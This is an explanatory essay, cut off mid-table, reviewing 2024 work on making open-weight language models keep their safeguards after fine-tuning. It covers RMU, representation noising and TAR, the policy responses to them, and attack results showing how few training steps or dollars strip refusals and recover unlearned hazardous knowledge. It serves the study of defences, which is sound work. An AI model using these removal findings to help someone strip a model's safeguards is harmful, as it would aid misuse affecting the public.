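# How the 2024 Forecasts of Durable Safeguards for Open-Weight Models Have Fared

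## Open weights, fine-tuning and what a durable safeguard would be

A durable safeguard, or tamper-resistant safeguard, is a protection against misuse that a developer builds into an AI model and that still works after someone else modifies the model. Such safeguards matter most for open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama 4 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, meaning that the company keeps the weights and users send in requests and get answers back.

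Open release lets a university group study the inner workings of a model it could never have paid to train, and lets a clinic run a model without sending patient notes to anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. But if a closed model can help someone make a weapon this year, a downloadable one may be able to do so next year, and its developer cannot recall it. In 2024, several research groups published training methods meant to keep a downloadable model safe even after someone retrains it for harm, and other groups have been trying to break those methods ever since.

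### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. The weights are the numbers it uses in that computation, and the small models common in safety experiments have seven or eight billion of them. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to make that text more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step, and the number of steps an attacker later runs is a common measure of the attacker's effort.

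What the model learns this way is spread across its weights, so a developer can't remove its knowledge of virology before release by deleting one part of the model.

Fine-tuning is more of the same on a much smaller set of data, usually questions paired with the answers that the trainer would like to see. Write θ for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change to them. Fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

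−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th question, aᵢ is the wanted answer, and p is the probability that the changed model assigns to that answer. A law firm can use this expression to train a model to draft contracts. The same expression can be used to train a model to answer questions about nerve agents, because no term in it refers to safety or preserves whatever else θ encoded.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them, so people with modest hardware can do it. Two runs of the same attack on the same model may end with quite different scores if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples.

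### What a download takes away

A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen requests and replies, look for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are, and close accounts. It can also replace a model that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall.

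All these controls operate at the interface between the user and the model, which the developer no longer runs after an open release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this the main point on which their advice for open and closed models differs. A filter is a separate program, so a person running the model on their own machine can leave it off. The developer can't monitor that person's traffic or ban them, because they don't need an account. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who already have a copy can pass it on.

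Developers can still ship filters alongside the weights, and honest users will probably keep them on. Against anyone else, the only protection is whatever the developer trained into the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an expert statement, treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest for much the same reason, describing risks that cross borders and cannot be reversed, and safeguards that are relatively easy to remove.

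### Hiding an ability and removing it

Refusal training is the standard way to put a safeguard into the weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or on human ratings that favour refusing, until the model declines that kind of request in general. This changes the model's responses but does not remove what it knows, such as its knowledge of chemistry.

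Unlearning goes after the knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, which is text on the subject that the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text on what it should keep. Training then pushes the model away from competence on the forget set while holding it close to its old behaviour on the retain set. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, combine the two aims in a single quantity to minimise:

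loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The larger α is, the more the training protects general ability, though the model forgets somewhat less. Their argument for unlearning concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A successful jailbreak of a model with refusal training gets at real knowledge, but the same success with an unlearned model should get nothing, because the knowledge is gone.

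That argument is weaker for open-weight models. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as a tool for companies that keep their models closed. Such a company can run the unlearning after any customer has fine-tuned the model, just before serving it. With open weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model after the unlearning. An unlearned model also gets low scores whether the knowledge has been removed from its weights or has only become hard to reach, and in the second case an attacker could recover it by fine-tuning.

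### The 2023 result

Before any of the 2024 methods appeared, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how well refusal training holds up under further training. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its servers. Both had been through extensive refusal training. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories drawn from what Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5.

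| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on Llama-2 took five training steps. Those steps are very unlikely to have taught the model 11 kinds of misconduct, most of which the ten examples can hardly have covered. The abilities must already have been in the weights, only weakly suppressed by safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues interpreted the result the same way, and concluded that the safety training of the day made "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

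They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, with no bad intent. One widely used collection raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. The researchers suggested that the model forgets its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but did not determine which. Either way, a well-meaning customer could lose part of the safeguard without noticing.

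The experiment's grades measure whether a response breaks the rules, not whether its instructions would work, so a fluent but useless recipe for a poison may well get a 5. The result therefore establishes that refusals are easy to remove, but not how dangerous this seven-billion-weight model from 2023 was without them.

By 2024, the standard way to state the problem was that a handful of fine-tuning steps defeats existing safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation and notes that some people considered the problem intractable. It proposes tamper-resistant training. Another group proposed representation noising, and Li and colleagues had already published an unlearning method called RMU.

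### Whom the safeguard has to stop

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. Almost all the practical questions concern the second condition, including how much harder removal is and for whom.

Researchers answer with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker is assumed to have and be able to do. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights, can change them freely, and can run roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone prepared to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, reasoning that such a person could train a model without safeguards instead. This limits how much any safeguard can be worth. Casper and colleagues say more bluntly that enough fine-tuning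 on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that work sufficiently burdensome.

Qi, Wei and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, such as explosives. The tools matter as much as the time, and an attacker who has a model's weights can do more than fine-tune it. They can also delete some of the weights, edit the model's internal signals as it runs, or merge it with another model. Testing a safeguard only against fine-tuning doesn't show that it resists these other attacks.

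Qi, Wei and colleagues also separate two goals that are easily confused. One is to prevent accidents, such as the clinic's model losing its refusals when it is fine-tuned on the clinic's own notes. The other is to stop a determined attacker, which they call worst-case security because the attacker needs only one success. The average outcome over many ordinary fine-tuning runs is a fair guide to the risk of accidents. But an attacker can repeat a run with new random seeds and keep the best result, so security should be judged by the highest score over all the runs, since an average will make the defence look stronger than it is.

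Tse and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a safeguard would achieve much if it stopped amateurs but not experts. They sort potential misusers into ordinary users who never touch the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users can then download it unless the hosting sites catch it.

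### Keeping score

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), built by Li and colleagues. The published conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive material and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, because a public list of weapon-making questions would itself be a hazard.

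According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. To check how well the test works as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, they also tried two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had set aside while writing the test as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, before and after unlearning.

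A safeguard can also do well on WMDP by making the model worse at everything. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting the weights with noise would give excellent tamper-resistance but leave the model useless. Researchers therefore report a general-knowledge score next to the WMDP score, most often from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, its biosecurity score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The MMLU average can hide larger losses in individual subjects. When they broke down the results for a smaller model by subject, they found that its college biology score held up but its virology score dropped sharply.

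To compare attacks on different models it helps to ask what part of the lost score an attack brings back:

recovered share = (score after the attack − 25) ÷ (score of the undefended model − 25)

A hypothetical model scores 70% on WMDP before its developer applies unlearning, which lowers the score to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. An attacker then fine-tunes the protected model and raises its score to 52%. The recovered share is (52 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 27 ÷ 45, which is 60%. If 25 were not subtracted, the share would appear to be 52 ÷ 70, about 74%, and a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still show 36% from guessing.

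The formula treats the protected model as if it started at chance. If unlearning had only brought the hypothetical model down to 30%, then 11% (5 ÷ 45) would count as recovered before the attack began. The share can also exceed 100% if the attacker's data teaches the model things it never knew. The result means little unless the amount of training is also reported, since reaching 60% after 50 training steps indicates a much weaker safeguard than reaching it after 5,000.

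Refusal has no chance level, so the recovered share does not apply to it. Researchers instead compare the rate of harmful answers before and after the attack, as in the 2023 experiment. Different groups use different requests and automatic judges, and some report an average harm score while others report the share of answers above a threshold. Two papers that both report a harmful-answer rate of 40% may therefore not describe equally compliant models.

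## What was predicted in 2024, and by whom

In a 2022 paper, *Self-Destructing Models*, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed training a model so that later retraining fails. They used BERT-style language models, which mostly classify text or fill gaps in it. They borrowed from meta-learning, in which a developer trains a model to be a good starting point for learning new tasks, but they wanted weights that would be a bad starting point for chosen harmful tasks. As Tamirisa and colleagues describe it, the method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and then adjusts the weights to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The paper's subtitle, *Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models*, describes a more modest aim than preventing misuse, and by 2024 some researchers hoped for more.

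### The researchers' claims

*Representation Noising Effectively Prevents Harmful Fine-tuning on LLMs* (large language models), a 2024 paper by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, was much narrower in scope than its title suggests. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the attacker in that paper can fine-tune the model but not delete weights or edit them directly, and succeeds only if the model starts answering harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that some more aggressive fine-tuning still broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that it did not withstand their attacks. The paper also circulated under a milder title, *Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Fine-tuning*.

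Tamirisa and colleagues built their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), on Henderson's idea. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they wrote that their results show that "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem" and that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They were more cautious in the body, writing that strong tamper-resistance "may be possible" and defining a tractable problem as one "on which progress can be made". Almost any improvement would make the problem tractable in that sense, so the claim could hardly turn out false.

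They also wrote that progress on the method would give regulators and developers a valuable tool by easing the dilemma that the same open model serves both researchers and attackers. They argued that existing tort law obliges developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so a company whose safeguards are easy to remove might be liable for the resulting harm.

The paper's most specific forecast concerns a gap that Tamirisa and colleagues found themselves. They attacked their protected models with 28 kinds of fine-tuning, and the safeguard failed against the two that used methods needing little compute, such as low-rank fine-tuning. "We hypothesize that future work could easily address this issue", they wrote, because an appendix experiment had shown that they could patch particular weaknesses. They suggested that a fix could be easy only for that gap, not for attacks other than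 fine-tuning, which they had not tested. Patching weaknesses one at a time makes a model secure only if there are not too many of them, and the appendix experiment could not show how many there were.

The TAR paper reports that the method preserves benign capabilities, but also describes a "modest trade-off" in general ability. It does not specify how large a loss would be too large.

Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, who helped supervise the project, presented the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in a talk dated 23 October 2024. He said "this method actually works" and called that "crazy and surprising to see" in large language models. He also said that the experiments used models about the size of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, that general-knowledge scores had fallen, and that the tests on refusal were smaller than those on dangerous knowledge. He did not predict whether the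 method would work on larger models or when a developer might adopt it.

None of these statements included a date or a probability. They were research claims about particular experiments, accompanied by hopes, and nobody wrote anything like "by the end of 2026 a major developer will release a model that depends on this". To treat them as forecasts, a reader has to decide what they predict.

### What policymakers asked for

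Three American policy documents of 2024 touched on the same problem, and all three put fairly little weight on durable safeguards.

The first came from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA weighed three options: restricting open weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights.

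NTIA discussed durable safeguards in one paragraph of its *Public Safety* chapter, where it wrote that "one mitigation that may work" is to weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing its weights. It added that there was "limited technical understanding" of how well different safeguards work, and that closed models' protections might turn out to be significantly better. It cited two papers on unlearning in support. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind when they wrote the first, the WMDP paper. Tamirisa and colleagues cite the second, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* by Lynch and colleagues, as evidence that existing unlearning fails against someone who holds the weights. NTIA raised the technique as a possibility and did not ask anyone to use it. The chapter put more emphasis on the judgement that no model of the time gave more help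 with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than open sources on the internet.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another agency in the Commerce Department, also published a draft in July, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST, wrote it. An appendix table of example safeguards includes training that makes it "more difficult for subsequent fine-tuning to remove safeguards", with a reference to Henderson's paper. It also lists filtering the training data, monitoring users, limiting access to the weights and, if nothing else is sufficient, not developing the model.

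NIST's draft guidance for developers was stricter, though voluntary. It advised them to release weights only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse, and to rely on a safeguard only if they had reliable evidence that it works. To justify a claim that some group could not misuse a model, they should have a red team (people who attack a system to test it) try to misuse it, with adequate resources and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. NIST also suggested leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after a release. Yet in the same draft, NIST described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent" and said that effective techniques for judging them under real-world conditions were lacking. A developer who wanted to rely on a durable safeguard would therefore have needed evidence that hardly anyone yet knew how to produce. NIST later published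 a second draft, with comments open until 15 March 2025.

California came closest to a legal duty. The bill known as SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, which is a very different scale from the models in the TAR experiments. State senator Scott Wiener amended it on 15 August 2024. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, summarised the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was senior policy counsel. Two of them matter here:

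- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout as the standard for developers. Calvin's explanation was that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties under the bill. If that person caused a disaster, the original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. An attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch would not count.

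California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards on a covered model and its derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned using less than a set amount of computing. Developers also had to describe how their testing assessed the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A company releasing the weights of a covered model would therefore have had to consider what could happen when someone else retrained it. But the bill did not name any technique for meeting these duties or require that safeguards survive fine-tuning. It was linked to tamper-resistant training only indirectly, because developers had to consider guidance from NIST, whose draft mentioned such training in one line of a table.

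The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate passed it a day later. The governor vetoed it, according to a 29 September entry in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), so no court had to decide whether reasonable care included a durable safeguard.

Qi, Wei and colleagues, citing NIST, wrote that policymakers had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a potential path. This is accurate, but the suggestion was brief. The expectation that regulators would be able to use such methods came mostly from the people developing them.

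### The doubters

Tamirisa and colleagues did not name the people who thought the problem intractable. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper on an internet forum, describes and rejects an argument for that view. According to this argument, work on making safeguards robust is futile because an attacker can fine-tune them away, or find the part of the model's internal signals that produces refusals and remove it. The paper responds that methods such as TAR can make tampering harder, and it recommends measuring how much harder. It contains no measurements itself and, according to a statement in the paper, was written within a day.

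Readers of the post raised two further objections. One worried that the word "promising" would make policymakers too optimistic, since nobody knew whether robust safeguards were achievable in time. This reader suggested that pausing AI development might be the best option if they were not. The writers agreed that they should have been more explicit about this. Another reader pointed out that removing dangerous text from a model's training data does not remove it from the internet, where a model able to do research could find it again. This objection applies even to a perfect safeguard, which would control only what is in the weights.

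In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described what happened to Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision not to give a model dangerous capabilities is "far from final". The case is a warning about trying to make a model safe by leaving capabilities out. It does not test the 2024 methods, because nobody had trained Evo to resist retraining.

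The most detailed criticism came in December 2024 from Qi, Wei and colleagues, including Henderson, whose 2022 paper had started this line of work. They re-tested TAR and representation noising and found both much weaker than reported. The group argued that durable safeguards are so difficult to test that the results can easily mislead people, including policymakers, about how much protection they are getting, but did not call the problem intractable. They asked developers to claim only what they had tested, against a clearly stated kind of attacker. They also allowed that future versions might be better, that the existing ones might already make attacks harder for some attackers, and that a safeguard that survived only well-meaning fine-tuning would still be progress.

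The disagreement was mainly about how much effort an attacker would need, and whether the developers' own tests were a good guide to it.

### Six propositions

"Tractable" and "actually works" are too vague to check against later results, so the propositions below restate the hopes of 2024 in testable form. These propositions are largely separate. For example, a safeguard could be much weaker than reported and still make attacks considerably harder.

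1. **The reported resistance holds when other researchers rerun the tests within the developers' stated threat model.** This is the claim about thousands of training steps, and the claim in the title of the representation noising paper. It fails if repeating an attack with new random seeds, or using another attack that the threat model allows, brings back most of what the safeguard had suppressed. Attacks that the developers excluded do not count against it.

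2. **The training removes the dangerous knowledge from the weights and does not just hide it.** Rosati and colleagues aimed at removal, and the case for unlearning depends on it. It fails if the model can answer again once someone rewords the question, or after a little further training on text that does not contain the answers. A model that had really lost the knowledge could do neither.

3. **Follow-up work closes the known gaps.** The main one is TAR's weakness against low-rank fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could easily fix. A repair counts if people outside the original group confirm it, and if it does not open a new gap or do serious further damage to the model.

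4. **The protected model largely keeps its general ability.** Since nobody fixed an acceptable loss in 2024, a fair test is whether people would still want to use the protected model over an unprotected one of similar size. That takes more than an MMLU score, because a model may pick the right option on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph. Mathematics, programming and harmless questions about biology all belong in the test.

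5. **Developers and regulators can rely on the safeguard when weights are released.** The best evidence would be a developer publishing weights that it would otherwise have withheld, or a regulator accepting the safeguard as grounds for release, after testing of the kind NIST described. A company that includes such a safeguard while basing its decision on something else, such as the model's limited abilities, has not relied on it.

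6. **Even when beaten, the safeguard raises the attacker's cost enough to matter.** This was Henderson's original hope, and Qi, Wei and colleagues left it open. For a baseline, NTIA cites a finding by Gade and colleagues (2023) that stripping the safety training from a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. Whether an increase matters depends on who is paying and what else they could use. A rise from $200 to $2,000 might put off a hobbyist. It would not stop a professional team, and it would achieve little against anyone who could download an equally capable model with no such safeguard.

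## The developers' own experiments in 2024

RMU, representation noising and TAR all protect a model by changing the signals inside it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called the word's activations or representation, and passes the list to the next layer. The last layer uses these numbers to predict the next word. If training scrambles the activations for a passage about a virus, the later layers get no useful input and the model predicts nonsense. It is hard to do this only for dangerous text, and in a way that further training cannot repair.

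### RMU

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. In the first version of the WMDP paper (March 2024), Li and colleagues called the method CUT, short for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper about whether models can resist training, uses the two names interchangeably, but the procedures differ slightly.

For CUT, the researchers gave the original model two short prompts. One told it that it was a novice at some subject, such as bioterrorism, and the other that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave them a direction, v, that stands for knowing less about the subject. Training then made two quantities small:

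forget loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c·v)‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h_old(x) is the original model's activations on a text x at one chosen layer, h_new(x) is the activations of the model in training at the same layer, and c is the strength of the push. The double bars denote distance. The forget loss is small when the model processes dangerous text as a novice would, and the retain loss is small when it processes other text as the original model did.

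The later procedure, RMU proper, doesn't use the novice and expert prompts. It pushes the activations for dangerous text toward c·u, where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, so all such text ends up with roughly the same meaningless activations. The retain loss works as before. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a more selective alternative, calls perturbations of this kind "unstructured, feature-agnostic" and points out that different pieces of knowledge share the same activations.

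Li and colleagues found they could measure both losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion weights. Their forget set for biosecurity contained scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on, but not the WMDP questions themselves, so a lower score could not come from the model unlearning the test. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

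They also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but decided against using them because ordinary encyclopedia text worked better. A retain set too similar to the forget set let the model relearn what it had just unlearned. This was an early sign of trouble for open-weight use, since an attacker can also find harmless biology texts.

On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, CUT lowered the biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is chance level. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biosecurity, left that score at 45.2% and lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points. LLMU lowered the biosecurity score by only six points but the MMLU score by 13.

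Li and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak prompt. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing.

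A linear probe finds knowledge only if a weighted sum of the activations reveals it, and the jailbreak test used only one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question. Neither test changed the weights, which an attacker with a downloaded copy would do first. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's changes to the weights are not interpretable. Inspecting the model therefore would not show what the training did, and in practice someone has to attack it to find out.

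### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful representations intact and only teaches the model to bypass them, which would explain why a few steps of fine-tuning undo that training. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information in those representations.

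The underlying idea is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the activations looked like random noise whatever the harmful request was, they would reveal nothing about it, and later layers could not build a harmful answer from them. Rosati and colleagues argue that low mutual information also makes a given amount of fine-tuning less likely to reach the harmful behaviour. Their proof uses a simplified model of how weights change during training.

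RepNoise minimises a sum with three parts:

loss = stability loss + α × noise loss − β × ascent loss

The stability loss is the model's prediction error on harmless questions and answers. The ascent loss is its prediction error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training increases this error. The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, layer by layer. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the three losses.

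The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned protected and unprotected copies on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates (the size of each change to the weights). A separately trained classifier scored the models' answers to harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives the range of average scores across the three learning rates.

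| Defence | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74–0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise loss | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |

These are average classifier scores, not refusal rates, so 0.12 does not mean that the model refused 88% of the questions. The gap is still large. Extra safety training, the obvious remedy, did not help, and the version without the noise loss withstood only the weakest attacks.

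Rosati and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply each defence changes the model. Without the noise loss, the defence mostly changed the last few layers, while full RepNoise changed the weights more evenly throughout the model. To check this, they repeated the defensive training with some layers frozen. When they froze roughly the first ten, the model scored about the same after attack as the undefended model. Freezing the last dozen made almost no difference. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, RMU is probably easy to undo, because it changes only three layers, but their main comparison did not include RMU.

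RepNoise reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the protected model learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original. But harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakened the defence. After training on one of the five tasks, the weakest harmful attack raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the attack came first. Rosati and colleagues noted that more harmless fine-tuning might undo the protection altogether.

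They also tested whether the defence covers harms it has not seen. They left five categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, out of the defensive training, then attacked with those categories. The scores stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. However, the withheld categories came from the same collection of questions as the rest, with the same style and sort of answers. The defence broke when the researchers attacked with the harmful requests from the 2023 experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Defensive training on harmful questions also failed to protect the model against fine-tuning on toxic text.

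This is the most damaging limit, because attackers choose their own data and have no reason to choose what the defender used. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attackers'. They also reported that RepNoise failed under more aggressive fine-tuning, was sensitive to the training settings, and needed matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect. In a footnote they wrote that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". The experiments support a claim about attacks that use data similar to the defender's, and the paper's introduction limits the claim to those attacks.

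### How TAR trains against an attack

RMU and RepNoise both change the model once and rely on that change lasting. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, instead follows Henderson's idea of simulating the attack during training.

The method has two stages. In the first, the developers apply an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, they used their own method, Random Mapping, which is related to RMU. It assigns a fixed random direction to each word in the vocabulary and trains the model so that, whenever the word appears in dangerous text, its activations in every layer line up with that direction. The model is also trained with an ordinary prediction loss on harmless text to preserve its general ability.

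The second stage is tamper-resistance training. The developers went through this loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, mostly on dangerous text, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, measure how well the safeguard is holding, using dangerous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Work out which change to the weights would have made the safeguard hold better, and apply it to the original model. Discard the copy.
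4. In the same update, include a correction that protects general ability.

Calculating the third step exactly would require tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 later updates, which would take far too much computation with eight billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so they can apply a correction calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original. They save more computation by treating every intermediate point of a 64-step attack as a shorter attack. The training still needed eight high-end graphics processors.

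In symbols, they look for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is small when the safeguard still holds after the attack. L_retain is the sum of the prediction error on harmless text and a term that keeps the activations on that text close to what they were after the first stage. The constants λ_TR and λ_retain set the relative weight of resistance and general ability. For biosecurity the developers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

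The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy, which for each word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Tamirisa and colleagues tried Henderson's approach of maximising the attacker's loss and found two problems. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training to maximise it can diverge. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss in later steps remained low, so an attacker would have recovered from the early spike.

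They therefore maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next words:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every word w in the vocabulary

Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and word fragments, so its maximum entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.76. TAR trains the weights so that, even after an attack, the model's predictions on dangerous text are nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary. An attacker's loss can't be low while the predictions are that uniform. With this training objective, the loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

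The effect also outlasted the 64 steps of the simulation. In one test in the September 2024 preprint, the developers ran a 1,000-step attack on dangerous biology text, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which means that the model typically gave the correct next word a probability of less than one in a thousand. The same attack on a model with LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss that indicates recovered knowledge. When the developers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations generally gave longer-lasting resistance, so a defender can get more protection by using more computing.

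### Dangerous knowledge after the attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues posted their paper on 1 August 2024 and revised it on 14 September. They added new experiments in a version dated 10 February 2025, which appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All the main results are for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, which scored 70.5% on the biosecurity part of WMDP without any safeguard.

| WMDP biosecurity | RMU | TAR |
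|---|---|---|
| Before attack, preprint | 31.2% | 24.0% |
| Average after 28 attacks, preprint | 57.7% | 31.3% |
| Recovered share, preprint | 72% | 14% |
| Before attack, ICLR version | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| Average after 26 attacks, ICLR version | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Recovered share, ICLR version | 88% | 22% |

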